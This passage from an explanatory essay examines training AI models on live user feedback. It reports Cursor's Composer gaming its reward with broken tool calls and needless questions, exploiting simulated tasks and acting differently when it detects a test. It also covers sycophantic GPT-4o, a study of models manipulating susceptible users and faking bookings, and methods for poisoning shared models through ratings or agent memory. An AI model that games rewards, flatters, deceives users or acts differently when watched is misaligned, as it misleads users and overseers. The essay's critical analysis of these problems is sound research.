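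In Cursor's A/B tests of an earlier version, Composer 1.5, the trained model's edits stayed in users' code 2.28 percent more often, users sent 3.13 percent fewer dissatisfied follow-up messages, and response times fell by 10.3 percent. These gains are modest, and Cursor gives no sample sizes or margins of error. It also has not disclosed the reward, which is based partly on the model's edits and may well include the two user reactions that the test measured. In that case, the test shows that training improved the measures it was optimizing, which is weaker evidence than an independent measure of the code would be.

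The training also went wrong in two instructive ways. Composer acts by calling tools, for example one that opens a file. At first Cursor discarded any training example that contained an invalid call. Composer then began to produce broken calls on tasks that it was likely to fail. To see why, suppose that success scores 1 and failure scores −1. A proper attempt with chance of success $q$ earns on average

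$$q - (1-q) = 2q - 1$$

which is negative when $q$ is below one half. A broken call earned nothing, because Cursor threw the example away, and on a hard task zero is the better score. Training didn't even have to reward the broken calls. It made failed attempts less likely, and since the probabilities of all possible actions add up to one, whatever the proper attempts lost went to the alternatives, including one that never lost anything. Cursor fixed the problem by keeping the broken calls and counting them as failures.

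The second hack was harder to tell apart from good behaviour, because Cursor wants the model to ask clarifying questions when a request is ambiguous. Composer learned to use these questions to put off risky edits, since it got no penalty for code it hadn't written. Because of a quirk in the reward, it was never penalised for asking too many questions, and without intervention it would have edited less and less. Cursor noticed the falling edit rate on its monitoring charts and changed the reward until the rate steadied.

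Both hacks depended on the score the developer gave the model for doing nothing. Tab's reward deliberately gives zero for showing no suggestion, because the programmer can simply keep typing. Composer's users, however, have asked for work, and an option that scores zero lets the model avoid it. Tencent had a milder form of this problem in a model trained without a reward. When too many of the training examples called for no suggestion, the model held back too often, so Dong and colleagues settled on one empty example for every ten with code.

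Faults in data handling caused many of Google's outages, so an engineer who knew the industrial record would have expected some kind of trouble here, but would have been less able to predict its form. When an advertising pipeline drops malformed records, the click model loses some data and perhaps some accuracy. The model outputs only a probability, so it cannot produce malformed records when it is likely to be wrong. Composer's actions, however, determined which examples were kept, so an ordinary data-cleaning rule became part of the reward.

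In Sequoia Capital's *How Cursor Trained Composer on Fireworks*, an interview from soon after the release of Composer 2, the model's research lead, Federico Cassano, said that Cursor was still updating the live model every few hours. He called the process "pretty inefficient" because expensive processors sit idle while the company waits for users to react. Dmytro Dzhulgakov of Fireworks, which supplied computing infrastructure for the training, described another disadvantage. In a simulation, the model can try one task 16 or 128 times, and training can compare the attempts. With a real user's request, the model gets only one attempt, and a strange result disrupts that user's work. Cassano also said that live training can't build a model from scratch, since nobody would use a bad model long enough to train it. He was shortening the time between updates but expected to lengthen it again as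 Composer took on longer tasks.

Longer tasks also make it harder to tell which step deserved the reward. According to Cursor's *Introducing Composer 2.5*, from May 2026, one failed tool call among hundreds barely affects the final score. Cursor therefore inserted a short hint at the point of the mistake, such as a list of the available tools, and trained the model to act there without the hint as it would with it. This is a version of the self-distillation that Patel had placed his hopes in. It corrects the bad tool call directly, whereas the live loop could only penalize the whole example.

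It is unclear whether the live loop is still running. Cursor did not mention it in the Composer 2.5 announcement or in its accounts of two larger models it trained with SpaceXAI. Cursor's *Introducing Grok 4.5* reports that the model's training included trillions of tokens of Cursor data, much of it showing how developers work with agents. So "trained alongside Cursor" meant, at least in part, that Grok was trained on records of past sessions, which is not the same as updating it from current ones. Cursor's *Introducing Grok 4.7* describes a longer reinforcement learning run on problems that take many hours. SpaceX completed its $60 billion purchase of Cursor in August, according to The Information's *Inside Musk’s First Address to Cursor*, and Bonifacic's *Cursor has been officially Grok-ified* (2026) reported on November 30 that the product was now called Grok Build.

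### Training a chatbot on hearts

Programmers judge Composer partly by whether its code works, but chatbot users often have no such test, and their feedback mostly reflects how an answer made them feel. Meta studied what happens when a model trains on such feedback. Users of the Meta AI chatbot can press and hold a message to add a heart, which they do for about 0.1 percent of messages. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained a reward model, P[Love], to predict which messages would get a heart. They trained it on a million examples, with enough hearted messages added to make up 10 percent of the total.

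Han and colleagues had sensible reasons for choosing hearts over other signals. New users whose first-day feedback had a 10 percentage point higher share of hearts had 8 percent higher odds of still being active a week or two later, compared with 5 percent higher odds for the same difference in thumbs-ups. These are correlations, and people who like a product both praise it and come back. P[Love] also predicted A/B test results well. Across ten earlier versions of the chatbot, its average score on a fixed set of prompts had a correlation of 0.95 with the change in hearts in those tests.

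The experiment compared three versions of Llama 3 70B that differed only in the weight given to the hearts. Meta trained all three on a helpfulness reward with weight 0.7 and a safety reward with weight 0.3, both based on paid annotators' judgements. The weight on P[Love] was 0 in the baseline, 0.1 in the "moderate" version and 0.3 in the "aggressive" one. Meta then gave each version at least a million prompts from real users.

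| | Baseline | Moderate | Aggressive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weight on P[Love] | 0 | 0.1 | 0.3 |
| Hearts from users, against baseline | – | +9.7% | +28% |
| Helpfulness score | 1.53 | 1.46 | 1.28 |
| Safety violations on adversarial prompts | 11.4% | 12.8% | 12.7% |
| Responses containing "bye" | 0.72% | 2.0% | 2.8% |

Because hearts are so rare, the 28 percent gain amounts to about 280 extra hearts per million prompts, though that is enough to rule out chance. Han and colleagues put the loss of helpfulness at 4 percent for the moderate version and 16 percent for the aggressive one. Those percentages are hard to interpret, because the score has no natural zero. The helpfulness model uses a standard method, the Bradley–Terry model, in which only differences between scores have a meaning. The chance that an annotator prefers answer A to answer B is

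$$P(A \succ B) = \sigma(r_A - r_B)$$

where $r_A$ and $r_B$ are the scores and $\sigma$ is the function that Google's click model uses to turn a total into a probability. The aggressive version scored 0.25 lower than the baseline, so annotators would prefer the baseline's answer roughly 56 percent of the time. For the moderate version it would be about 52 percent. The cost in helpfulness was therefore real at the higher weight and slight at the lower one.

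The most obvious reward hack was saying "bye". People often leave a heart at the end of a pleasant conversation, so messages containing "bye" in the training data were twice as likely as the average message to have one. P[Love] learned this association, and the chatbot learned to say goodbye, even though goodbyes were a sign that a good conversation was ending and not what made it good. When a user typed gibberish, the aggressive version said goodbye, and when the user typed more gibberish, it said goodbye again.

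Han and colleagues report no visible reward hacking in the moderate version, because it didn't repeat itself in this way. That reading is generous, since the moderate version's use of "bye" had nearly tripled, and both versions trained on hearts asked about half as many follow-up questions as the baseline.

The goodbyes also account for little of the gain in hearts. If a message with "bye" earns hearts at twice the usual rate, as in the training data, then using the word in about 2 more responses per hundred, as the aggressive version did, would raise the number of hearts by about 2 percent. Tone probably explains most of the other 26 points. The answers became more cheerful and gained exclamation marks, and hearts rose most in role-play, relationship support and companionship. P[Love] was poor at distinguishing true answers from false ones, so it could hardly have made the model more accurate.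 The number of hearts doesn't show whether the warmer tone is an improvement or a hack, because that depends on what the warmth replaces.

Users' reactions also worked against safety training. People seldom put a heart on a refusal, even a justified one, so P[Love] sometimes penalized valid refusals. Han and colleagues tried to filter such cases out of the training data, but this helped only marginally. They then left the data mostly as it was and relied on the separate safety reward to offset the penalty, which mostly worked. Violations rose by a little over one percentage point in both heart-trained versions, and tripling the weight on hearts didn't raise them further. But this result depended on a safety reward that Meta had built from experts' judgements, not from users' feedback.

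Meta's short-term fix was to give the hearts less weight. Han and colleagues suggest that a later version could reward hearts only where the helpfulness score is already high. *Optimizing Sparse Outcomes Through Dense Behavioral Signals via Value-Guided Preference Distillation* (2026) instead predicts several user behaviours over different periods rather than a single reaction. A developer can then see which behaviour a hack exploits and turn that one into a penalty. YouTube made a similar change when it added viewer surveys to watch time.

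### OpenAI's sycophantic update

Meta A/B tested its heart-trained versions on real users. OpenAI made a similar change to a product with 500 million weekly users. It finished rolling out an update to GPT-4o on April 25, 2025, and the new version was sycophantic, meaning it flattered users and agreed with them regardless of the merits of what they said. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), it also validated people's doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

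This was an ordinary periodic release, the latest of several large updates OpenAI had made to the model over the previous year. It combined several changes, including one that added thumbs-up and thumbs-down data from ChatGPT as an extra reward signal. OpenAI believes that the changes together weakened its main reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check", and that users' ratings probably added to the shift because people sometimes favour agreeable answers. In an earlier post, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said that it had focused too much on short-term feedback. It has published no test that adds or removes the thumbs data alone, so it is uncertain how much of the harm came from the ratings. The explanation fits Meta's experiment, in which giving users' approval more weight changed the model's tone and left less room for the other goals.

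Before the launch, OpenAI ran the checks that an industrial team would run. The offline tests, including most of those on behaviour, looked good, and an A/B test with a small group of users suggested that they liked the new version. None of the launch tests measured sycophancy. Some of the expert testers, who talk to each new model at length, said that its behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI relied on the test results and launched it.

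The New York Times later investigated that decision. The Decoder's *OpenAI's drive to make ChatGPT more agreeable left it validating user delusions* summarizes the investigation and describes a version, labelled "HH" internally, that won the A/B tests because users came back more often. The team responsible for the model's tone warned that it was sycophantic, but management released it anyway. OpenAI had written that its hands-on testers did not explicitly flag sycophancy. The two accounts differ on how clear the warning was, but in both, OpenAI gave more weight to a favourable A/B test than to the concerns of people who had noticed a problem.

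OpenAI monitored early use of the update over the weekend and by Sunday, April 27, could see that something was wrong. It changed the model's system prompt that night to limit the damage and on Monday began restoring the previous version, which took about a day. Chief executive Sam Altman called the model "too sycophantic and annoying" (Goldman, 2025, *OpenAI reversed an update that made ChatGPT a suck-up*).

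### Do real users expose reward hacks?

Jackson and colleagues at Cursor argue that live training should be safer than these cases suggest, because real users want their work done and will notice when a model cheats. In a simulation, cheating just produces a higher score and nobody objects, but with real users each attempted hack "essentially becomes a bug report". They accept that live training also gives a model more to exploit, since every step between a user's reaction and the final reward is a possible weak point.

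Composer 2.5 found ways to exploit its simulated tasks. One task was to rebuild a feature that had been deleted from a program. In one case the model recovered part of the missing code from a leftover cache file, and in another it decompiled a program to reconstruct what it needed. No user was waiting for the result, so Cursor had to find these tricks with AI monitoring tools. Cassano has also said that the model sometimes recognizes a simulated environment and tries tricks there that it doesn't use in production.

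The hacks from Cursor's live training support a more limited claim, though, which is that live use helped by giving the engineers a metric to watch. Cursor caught the needless questions by watching the edit rate, which changed because the hack made the model do less of its job. Cursor doesn't explain how it discovered the broken tool calls, and it doesn't mention user complaints in either case. Programmers who got a question when they wanted an edit were presumably annoyed, but their annoyance didn't lower the reward enough to stop the behaviour.

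Real users tried the faulty version of GPT-4o before its release, and they approved of it. A broken tool call leaves a programmer with nothing, whereas a flattering answer pleases the user, and a thumbs-up records that the user was pleased. User feedback therefore rewarded the hack when it should have exposed it. A larger A/B test would not have helped, because it would have measured the same preference more precisely.

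Meta's experiment produced both kinds of hack at once. The model's endless goodbyes must irritate anyone who wants to keep talking, while its cheerful tone pleased people. The A/B test measured only their combined effect, which was 28 percent more hearts. Han and colleagues found the goodbyes by reading conversations and counting how often one word appeared, and they admit that inspecting a model's behaviour by hand doesn't scale.

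Hacks that please users may also become harder to see as models improve. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) treats sycophancy as a form of reward hacking, in which a reward model learns to favor answers that mirror the user's views. It links greater sycophancy in larger models to their skill at inferring what a user believes. Crude flattery is easy to spot, but users have little reason to complain about a subtler form the survey describes, in which a model builds a good argument for the user's existing opinion and leaves out the evidence against it, without ever saying that it agrees.

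Users seem to object to flattery when it becomes embarrassing, but it can do harm well before that. Cursor's best evidence is that users exposed GPT-4o within days. But they complained after the release, outside the test that was supposed to catch such problems, and because the flattery had become absurd. There are signs that a milder form had been passing without much protest. *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025) traces the trouble back to March, a month before the update, when Altman and other executives received puzzling emails from people who were having incredible conversations with ChatGPT. It also reports that nearly 50 people had mental health crises during conversations with the chatbot, and an update that lasted a few days can't account for most of them. According to The Decoder, the version that OpenAI restored also had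 problems with sycophancy.

Coding gives users better protection, because a program either runs or fails and the programmer has to deal with the result. But code that runs and looks tidy can still contain a security flaw that nobody notices for a year. By Cursor's measure of whether an edit stays in the codebase, that code would be a success. Cursor has reported no case like this, but its published measures would be unlikely to reveal one.

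Continuous training would probably make it harder to catch a chatbot's hacks that please users. OpenAI changed GPT-4o in one large step, so people could compare it with the version they had used the week before, and OpenAI had an obvious version to restore. If OpenAI had instead trained on thumbs-ups in a five-hour cycle like Cursor's, each checkpoint would have been slightly more agreeable than the last. Comparing each checkpoint only with its predecessor would have shown that users slightly preferred the new one every time.

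## Would honest and hostile users distort what the model learns?

A model that trains on its users' reactions learns from data that its own outputs helped to produce. This feedback loop can distort what a recommender learns even when every user is honest. Dishonest users can also manipulate the data, because anyone with an account can click, rate and complain. Companies that run recommenders and spam filters have dealt with both problems for years. The problems would be harder to manage in a general-purpose model, because all its users share the same weights and the people it harms are often not the people who rate it.

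### How a recommender locks in an accident

Suppose a recommender has two new videos and no click data on either. If everybody saw both, 10 percent of people would click on A and 15 percent on B, so B is the better choice. The recommender first shows each video to ten people, and from then on it shows whichever has the higher click rate so far.

B has a $0.85^{10} \approx 0.20$ chance of getting no clicks from its ten people, and A has a $1 - 0.9^{10} \approx 0.65$ chance of getting at least one. Both happen in about 13 percent of launches. B's recorded click rate is then zero. A's recorded rate may fall as more people see it, but it can't fall to zero, so the recommender never shows B again. After a million more views, its estimate of A's click rate is almost exact, but it still has only ten observations of B.

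More data doesn't help, because all of it is about A. Checks like the hourly ones in Google's ad system wouldn't help either, because they only score predictions about items people saw, and the predictions about A are very accurate. The usual remedy is exploration, sometimes showing items the model doesn't favour to learn about them. If B got one view in a hundred, it would get about 1,500 clicks over those million views, and the recommender would correct its mistake long before the end.

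Repeated retraining can spread such accidents across a whole catalogue. Chaney and colleagues (2017), in *How Algorithmic Confounding in Recommendation Systems Increases Homogeneity and Decreases Utility*, simulated recommenders that learn from people who are already following recommendations. According to *T-RECS* (2021), which rebuilt the simulation, one version of each recommender trains once, after 50 rounds of random recommendations, while the other starts after 10 rounds and retrains after every further round. Chaney and colleagues found that training on data shaped by earlier recommendations made users' behaviour more alike than perfectly matched recommendations would have, and left the users no better off. They also warn that offline tests using a live system's records favour recommenders similar to the one that produced those records, so the tests can reject a change that would break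 this feedback loop.

### When tastes change too

In the two-video example people's tastes stay fixed. Jiang, Chiappa and colleagues (2019), in *Degenerate Feedback Loops in Recommender Systems*, a DeepMind study, asked what happens if recommendations also change what people like. Their simulated user clicks on an item with a probability $p$ that rises with the user's interest in it. A click changes that interest by $\delta$, and an ignored recommendation changes it by $-\delta$, so the average change is

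$$\delta p - \delta(1-p) = \delta(2p - 1)$$

For an item with a positive $\delta$, this is above zero whenever the user clicks more than half the time. An item the user already likes therefore becomes steadily more attractive, and one the user mostly ignores becomes less so.

Jiang and colleagues ran five recommenders for 5,000 rounds, each showing five items per round. Four of them quickly narrowed to the five items whose appeal grew fastest with clicks, and the user's interests narrowed with them. The fifth picked items at random, which slowed the narrowing but didn't stop it. A recommender given the user's exact interests narrowed them faster than those that had to estimate them from clicks. Exploration, which fixes the two-video accident, can also speed up the narrowing because it helps the system find the most habit-forming items. In this model, a steady supply of new items and a limit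 on how often the user sees each one prevent the narrowing.

Much of the simulation's result follows from its assumptions that interest can grow without limit and that nobody tires of an item with a positive $\delta$. Jiang and colleagues cite studies of real platforms with conflicting findings on whether recommendations narrow what people see. The simulation is better evidence about what would speed up such a loop than about how strong the loop is in practice.

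A recommender can also score higher by changing users' tastes. In *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, Carroll and colleagues (2022) trained recommenders on simulated users and scored them by the tastes users acquired during the simulation and by their original tastes. A recommender trained without restrictions scored 7.49 by the acquired tastes but −0.08 by the original ones. Another, trained with a penalty for shifting preferences, scored 5.28 and 6.21, respectively. A developer who measures only current engagement would choose the first recommender, despite its much lower score by users' original tastes.

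### Learning whom to manipulate

A chatbot's training data has the same gap as the video recommender's. The developer learns how a user reacted to the answer the model gave, but not how the user would have reacted to a different one. Random sampling provides some exploration, since the model can answer the same question in different ways. But once a model has almost stopped giving a certain kind of answer, such as "I don't know," users rarely get a chance to reward that kind of answer.

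A chatbot can also learn what it can get each user to approve of. *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll et al., 2024) tested this with simulated users, played by language models. The researchers mainly studied Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small open model that had already had safety training, and in most tests the same model also played the users. In each round, the users gave some conversations a thumbs-up or thumbs-down, and the researchers trained the chatbot on those ratings, then used the updated version in the next round. Cursor trains Composer in a similar cycle, but with real programmers instead of simulated users.

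The researchers chose situations in which users might reward bad behaviour. In one, a user talking to a therapy chatbot wanted to do something self-destructive, such as taking drugs, and liked being encouraged. In another, a user asked for a flight booking, and the booking tool failed with an error the user couldn't see. Within a few rounds, the model was encouraging drug use and reporting bookings it had not made.

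To test whether a few susceptible users were enough to cause this, Williams and colleagues reran the therapy case with only 2 percent of users susceptible. The model learned to encourage those users while giving everyone else sound advice. It identified them from background descriptions that suggested they were gullible or dependent on the chatbot. It also targeted them when their descriptions didn't mention gullibility but differed from other users' in some other way.

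Simple arithmetic shows why the other 98 percent gave no protection. Suppose that encouragement gains one point from a susceptible user and loses one point with anybody else. A model that treats all users alike would earn an average of

$$0.02 \times 1 - 0.98 \times 1 = -0.96$$

from encouraging them, and training would stamp the behaviour out. A model that can recognise the susceptible users can encourage them alone, which gains 0.02 points per user on average and loses nothing elsewhere. The majority's ratings are about different conversations, so they don't count against what the model does with the minority. A smaller minority would slow the learning down, but the reward would still point the same way.

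The obvious remedies worked poorly. Adding standard safety examples changed the behaviour little, even when they made up three quarters of the training data. Having another model remove harmful conversations from the data helped more, but in the booking case the chatbot stopped lying and began talking users out of booking. The original model and the one that targeted 2 percent of its users showed no difference on published tests for sycophancy and toxicity. Larger models, with up to 27 billion parameters, also learned harmful behaviour when Williams and colleagues trained them on such feedback.

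The study's weakness is that the researchers designed the users who rewarded harm, so it shows what training does if such users exist but not how many there are. *Moloch's Bargain* (El and Zou, 2025) found a related pattern, also with simulated audiences. Models trained to win more customers raised sales by 6.3 percent and deceptive marketing by 14.0 percent, and models trained for social media raised engagement by 7.5 percent and disinformation by 188.6 percent, even when instructed to stay truthful. The last figure is a relative increase, so it is hard to interpret without the starting rate. The paper studied persuasion of an audience, so it does not replicate the finding that models single out susceptible users.

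Real ratings suggest that some users reward answers that may harm them. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) sampled more than 500,000 conversations that users of Claude had rated. Software flagged those in which Claude might distort a user's beliefs, make moral judgements on the user's behalf or take over personal decisions. The flagged conversations had a higher share of thumbs-ups than average. So did conversations in which users had visibly adopted a false belief, presumably because they didn't know it was false. The share was well below average when users had visibly acted on Claude's advice or judgement against their own values, and many of these users expressed regret. Ratings can therefore catch some of this harm, but only if the user notices it before rating the conversation.

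Sharma and colleagues' data are limited because each rating covers a whole conversation, and nobody knows how the same user would have rated a more careful answer. In ordinary use, fewer than one conversation in a thousand carried a severe risk of distorting the user's beliefs, but the 2 percent experiment gives reason to worry about even rare cases.

The same study found that the developer's choice of reward matters. Sharma and colleagues used Anthropic's preference model, a reward model trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers, to pick the best of up to 32 candidates. Disempowering answers became neither more nor less common. The preference model seems to have removed most of the bias toward such answers that comes from raw thumbs-ups.

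### Would objections wear down refusals?

Users can also shift a model's behavior without trying to manipulate it, by objecting when it refuses a request. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* (2026) describes a hypothetical coding assistant that refuses a request because it looks like hacking. The user replies that they are a security professional testing their own systems, which is usually true. A model that updates on user satisfaction learns that people who object tend to be legitimate, and over thousands of conversations it refuses less and less.

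The scenario may overstate how good the training signal is, because the erosion doesn't depend on most users being honest. If 95 of 100 people who object are legitimate and the model gives in to everyone, all 100 are satisfied, including the five with bad intentions. The people whose systems those five break into aren't in the conversation, so they can't give it a thumbs-down. A spam filter gets better feedback, because the recipient of a bad message suffers from the mistake and can report it.

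No published experiment seems to have tested this whole scenario, but several studies address parts of it. Kireyev (2026), in *RAW*, measured whether refusals drive users away. Chatbots sample their answers partly at random, so the same model sometimes refuses a request and sometimes grants a nearly identical one. Kireyev compared such pairs in two large public collections of conversations. In seven of the 13 combinations of model and collection with enough data, a refusal lowered the chance that the user sent another message by between 3 and 17 percentage points. In the other six, the effect was indistinguishable from zero. The original GPT-4 of March 2023 had the largest drop, while GPT-4.1-mini had almost none. A developer that trained for continued conversation would therefore penalise refusals for some models and groups of users but not for others.

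Users penalize refusals more heavily in direct votes. Kireyev cites Pasch's study of about 50,000 votes on Chatbot Arena, where people compare two models' answers. Answers that refused on ethical grounds won 8 percent of the time, compared with 36 percent for other answers.

People also seem to react to a refusal itself much more than to the reason for it. In *Let Them Down Easy!* (2025), participants rated how ethically appropriate a chatbot's response was. The way the model responded accounted for about 22 percent of the variation in their ratings, and the user's intent for 0.04 percent. If that holds for ordinary feedback, the ratings would give a model very little information about whether a refusal was justified.

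*User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues* (Liu, Zhang and Choi, 2025) looked for feedback, such as praise or complaints, in users' follow-up messages and found evidence on both sides. The requests that led to praise were slightly more toxic than average, and a reading of them showed users praising models for not refusing improper requests. Some used praise to coax a model into going further. But refusals made up less than 3 percent of responses and were no more common before complaints than before praise. Most complaints were about bad answers. If a model were trained on all of this feedback, only a small part would discourage refusals, so its tendency to refuse might erode slowly.

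A model sometimes refuses because it doesn't know the answer, rather than because the request is dangerous. *When AI Says "I Am Unable to Answer"* (2026) found that people were more satisfied with made-up answers than with refusals. When refusals were infrequent, explaining them raised satisfaction with them from 1.23 to 1.91 on the study's scale, but overall satisfaction stayed slightly below that of a group who never met a refusal. A model trained on satisfaction could learn to explain its refusals better, which would be welcome, but it could also learn to guess instead of refusing.

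These findings suggest that a model trained on approval alone would likely come to refuse less often. They are weaker evidence that this would happen if the developer added a separate safety reward. Meta did so in its experiment with hearts, and violations rose by only about a percentage point.

### Attackers who vote

Spammers have been trying to retrain Gmail's filter for years. When a user marks a message as "not spam", the report becomes a training label, which can make the filter slightly less likely to treat similar messages as spam. In *Attacks against machine learning*, an account of Google's defences against abuse, Bursztein (2018) reports that some of the most advanced spammer groups regularly mark huge numbers of their own messages as "not spam". Google saw at least four large attempts between late November 2017 and early 2018. Bursztein doesn't report how much damage, if any,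 they did. Gmail combined several classifiers with a record of senders' reputations, so an attacker who skewed one part still had to get past the others.

Attackers can also make a system too strict. Bursztein describes users of the message board 4chan leaving thousands of one-star reviews to lower the rating of CNN's app in the app stores, and a black-market post about how to "use Google" to take out a competitor. In 2008, Nelson, Barreno and colleagues showed that an attacker who controlled 1 percent of the training messages could make SpamBayes, an open-source spam filter, useless, and that a more focused attack could stop a victim from receiving particular legitimate emails.

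The best-known chatbot case, Microsoft's Tay, is weaker evidence than its reputation suggests because Microsoft has never published a technical account of whether conversations changed Tay's weights. Microsoft put Tay on Twitter on March 23, 2016, and withdrew it within a day because it was posting racist and abusive messages. Peter Lee of Microsoft Research blamed a coordinated attack on a vulnerability but did not explain the vulnerability. Some of the worst messages were text that users had told Tay to repeat, so the popular story that trolls taught it to be racist may be only partly true.

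Meta prepared for trolls more openly. In August 2022 it released BlenderBot 3, a public chatbot meant partly to collect feedback for research, and published work on separating helpful users from hostile ones. In *Learning from data in the mixed adversarial non-adversarial case*, Ju and colleagues (2022) trained a classifier to recognise unsafe messages from labels supplied by simulated helpers and trolls. Its error rate was 4 percent when all the contributors were helpers and 31 percent when half were trolls who reversed their labels. Removing all the trolls' data, which is the best a perfect troll detector could do, lowered the rate to 8 percent. The rate stayed above 4 percent because the classifier had half as much data to learn from. The methods that came closest to 8 percent judged each contributor by their whole record, because a single wrong label may be an honest mistake.

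Such methods need hostile users to stand out from honest ones, and they may not stand out in their feedback on refusals. A troll who praises a model for dropping a refusal looks much like an impatient programmer who does the same.

### Poisoning a shared model

Ratings alone can change a language model's factual claims as well as its tone. *LLM Hypnosis* (Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues, 2025) tested an attacker who, like an ordinary user, could only write prompts and rate the answers. The researchers trained models with 7 billion parameters on a mix of the attacker's ratings and ordinary ones. When 10 percent of 2,000 examples came from the attacker, the main model chose a false statement about an invented animal in up to 65 percent of multiple-choice tests, up from 5 percent. It chose false financial news 81 percent of the time, up from 34 percent. Its general test scores hardly changed,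 so an ordinary benchmark would not have revealed the attack.

The attack mostly failed when the model wrote freely, which is harder to influence than a choice between two statements. When asked open questions about the invented animal or the news, the model went back to what it had known before. Even when half of 10,000 examples were poisoned, only 16 percent of its free answers contained the false claim. The exception was code, where the original 200 poisoned examples led the model to include the attacker's security flaw in 60 percent of its programs. Hillel and colleagues suggest that it is easier to make a model favour something it already knows how to do than to teach it a new fact. If so, it is more realistic to worry about attackers instilling bad habits than planting false facts.

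Agents that learn from experience offer another way in. Most of the 2026 experiments involve agents that save lessons in memory and leave their weights alone, and the survey *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents* (2026) separates several attacks that the phrase "memory poisoning" lumps together, such as planting false material from outside and planting material that takes effect much later. The newer attacks are hard to filter because nothing in them is false:

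- *OEP* (2026) exploits lessons that are correct where the agent learned them and wrong elsewhere. The agent turns them into overly general rules.
- In *Benign Alone, Harmful Together* (2026), every task and every saved lesson has to look harmless when judged separately, and the damage comes from the combination.
- *Poisoning Self-Evolving Security Policies in LLM Agents* (2026) turns an agent's defences against it. The agent correctly recognises a real attack, learns too broad a rule from it, and then refuses legitimate actions. Nelson and colleagues' focused attack on email had the same effect.

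Under Patel's proposal for continual learning, training would move what an agent has learned in context into the weights. A bad lesson would then be much harder to remove than a bad note, which a developer can delete once somebody finds it. *Comprehensive AI governance requires addressing non-model capability gains* (Goemans, Altman and colleagues, 2026), a policy paper by Google DeepMind staff, warns that malicious users could make a safe model drift into unsafe behaviour by poisoning its data.

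Manipulating a shared coding model could also do more damage than fooling a spam filter. A spammer who gets past Gmail's filter may affect every Gmail user, but the damage is limited to unwanted mail, and the filter tends to recover because recipients report what got through. Somebody who shifts a shared coding model towards a security flaw could put that flaw into the software of thousands of companies. The code would still run, so programmers' reactions would be unlikely to expose the flaw and might even reinforce it. The attacker also has more to gain than a spammer, which would justify spending more on fake accounts.

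### Does a large crowd drown out the attacker?

Developers can reply that a popular product collects too much feedback for any one person to matter. This is a good answer to an attack that needs a fixed share of the data. To supply 1 percent of Cursor Tab's 400 million daily requests, an attacker would have to send four million a day, and engineers would probably notice.

The answer is weaker if the attacker needs only a fixed number of examples. Hillel and colleagues found signs of this in their test with false financial news, where 100 poisoned examples still produced the false choice 73 percent of the time after they added 10,000 clean ones. They suggest that the poisoned examples all push the weights in one direction, and that ratings of unrelated conversations don't cancel this effect because they push in other directions. They also cite Souly and colleagues, who found that the number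 of poisoned documents mattered more than their share of the training data.

If that explanation is right, honest users protect against an attacker only when they rate answers about the same narrow subject. Millions of people may rate answers about sorting a list in Python, but an attacker can choose a subject that hardly anyone rates, such as a small company's software library. The 98 percent of users in Williams and colleagues' experiment failed to protect the other 2 percent for much the same reason.

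However, 100 examples among 10,000 is about 1 percent, the same share that ruined SpamBayes. Nobody has shown that 100 ratings among 100 million would still affect a model. The result also comes from multiple-choice tests, where the attack worked best, and commercial developers filter their data in ways the experiment did not include.

When a model learns from live feedback, attackers benefit because honest users rarely rate anything. Users of Meta's chatbot heart about one message in a thousand, so someone who hearts every message has as much influence per message as a thousand ordinary users. Meta's reward model would have done little to prevent this, because Han and colleagues did no major filtering of its training data and deliberately kept adversarial examples. Rapid updates also help attackers by quickly showing them whether they have succeeded. Bursztein advises companies to give attackers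 as little information as possible and to delay it, but a model that updates every five hours lets them test the result the same day and adjust.

Large volumes of data therefore protect common, heavily rated behaviour much better than rare behaviour. A cap on each user's influence would narrow the gap, though attackers can buy more accounts. Neither more data nor a cap helps where honest users' own ratings are biased, as they may be on refusals, and more data only makes the effect of that bias more consistent.

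## Would safety training survive a stream of small updates?

A model can become less cautious even when nobody objects to its refusals. If a developer trains a chat model to summarise German news articles, the model may then agree to dangerous requests more often, even though the articles contain nothing harmful. In this form of catastrophic forgetting, the model loses a safety habit but keeps its skills. Most of the evidence comes from small open models trained for only a few rounds, whereas a model that learns from use would go through hundreds.

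### Why harmless data can weaken refusals

Let $L_{\text{new}}$ be the error on the current batch of training data, and $L_{\text{old}}$ the error on some earlier behaviour, such as refusing to help build a weapon. One small step with learning rate $\eta$ changes the old error by about

$$\Delta L_{\text{old}} \approx -\eta\,\nabla L_{\text{old}} \cdot \nabla L_{\text{new}}$$

The step improves both behaviours if the two gradients point in roughly the same direction, but if they point in opposing directions, their dot product is negative and the old behaviour gets worse. Ordinary training computes only the new gradient, so nothing in it prevents this.

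Google's ad-click model has much less of this problem. Its gradient for one event is $(p - y)\,x$, so the dot product of two events' gradients contains the factor $x_{\text{old}} \cdot x_{\text{new}}$, which is zero if the events have no features in common. A click on an ad for running shoes can change the estimate for a ski holiday ad only through the features they share. In a language model, almost all the weights contribute to every answer, so learning one thing nearly always affects others a little.

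Refusals seem especially easy to disturb. *SafeAnchor* (2026) cites work by Qi and colleagues showing that safety training is concentrated in the first few tokens of an answer. A model that starts with an apology usually goes on to refuse, and one that starts by agreeing usually goes on to help. In a typical set of harmless tasks, every answer starts by helping, so training on it pushes the model toward starting that way.

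Researchers disagree about the cause. Earlier researchers blamed a few unusual training examples, overly aggressive training settings, or the way error changes as the weights move. *When Safety Routing Breaks* (2026) argues instead that harmless training disrupts a mechanism that produces refusals, located near the model's output. That would also explain why a model can recover its refusals after losing them.

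In *Preserving Safety During Sequential Fine-Tuning*, Ruellan and Benavides-Prado (2026) trained two open models, Mistral-7B and Llama-3-8B, on code completion, German news summaries and science questions, one after the other, with 5,000 examples of each. For each task, they trained a LoRA adapter and merged it into the model before starting the next. They tried all six orders, and both models ended up complying with more harmful requests than they had at the start. The size of the increase depended largely on which task came last, so testing a model after one kind of update is a poor way to predict its safety after the next.

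### Forgetting that no one sees

Engineers can soon tell when an ad model has forgotten something useful. If a click model has forgotten how people search for winter coats, for example, its errors rise in the first cold week. The rise appears in the hourly results because the model predicts each event before learning from it. The new coat searches also supply the data it needs to relearn.

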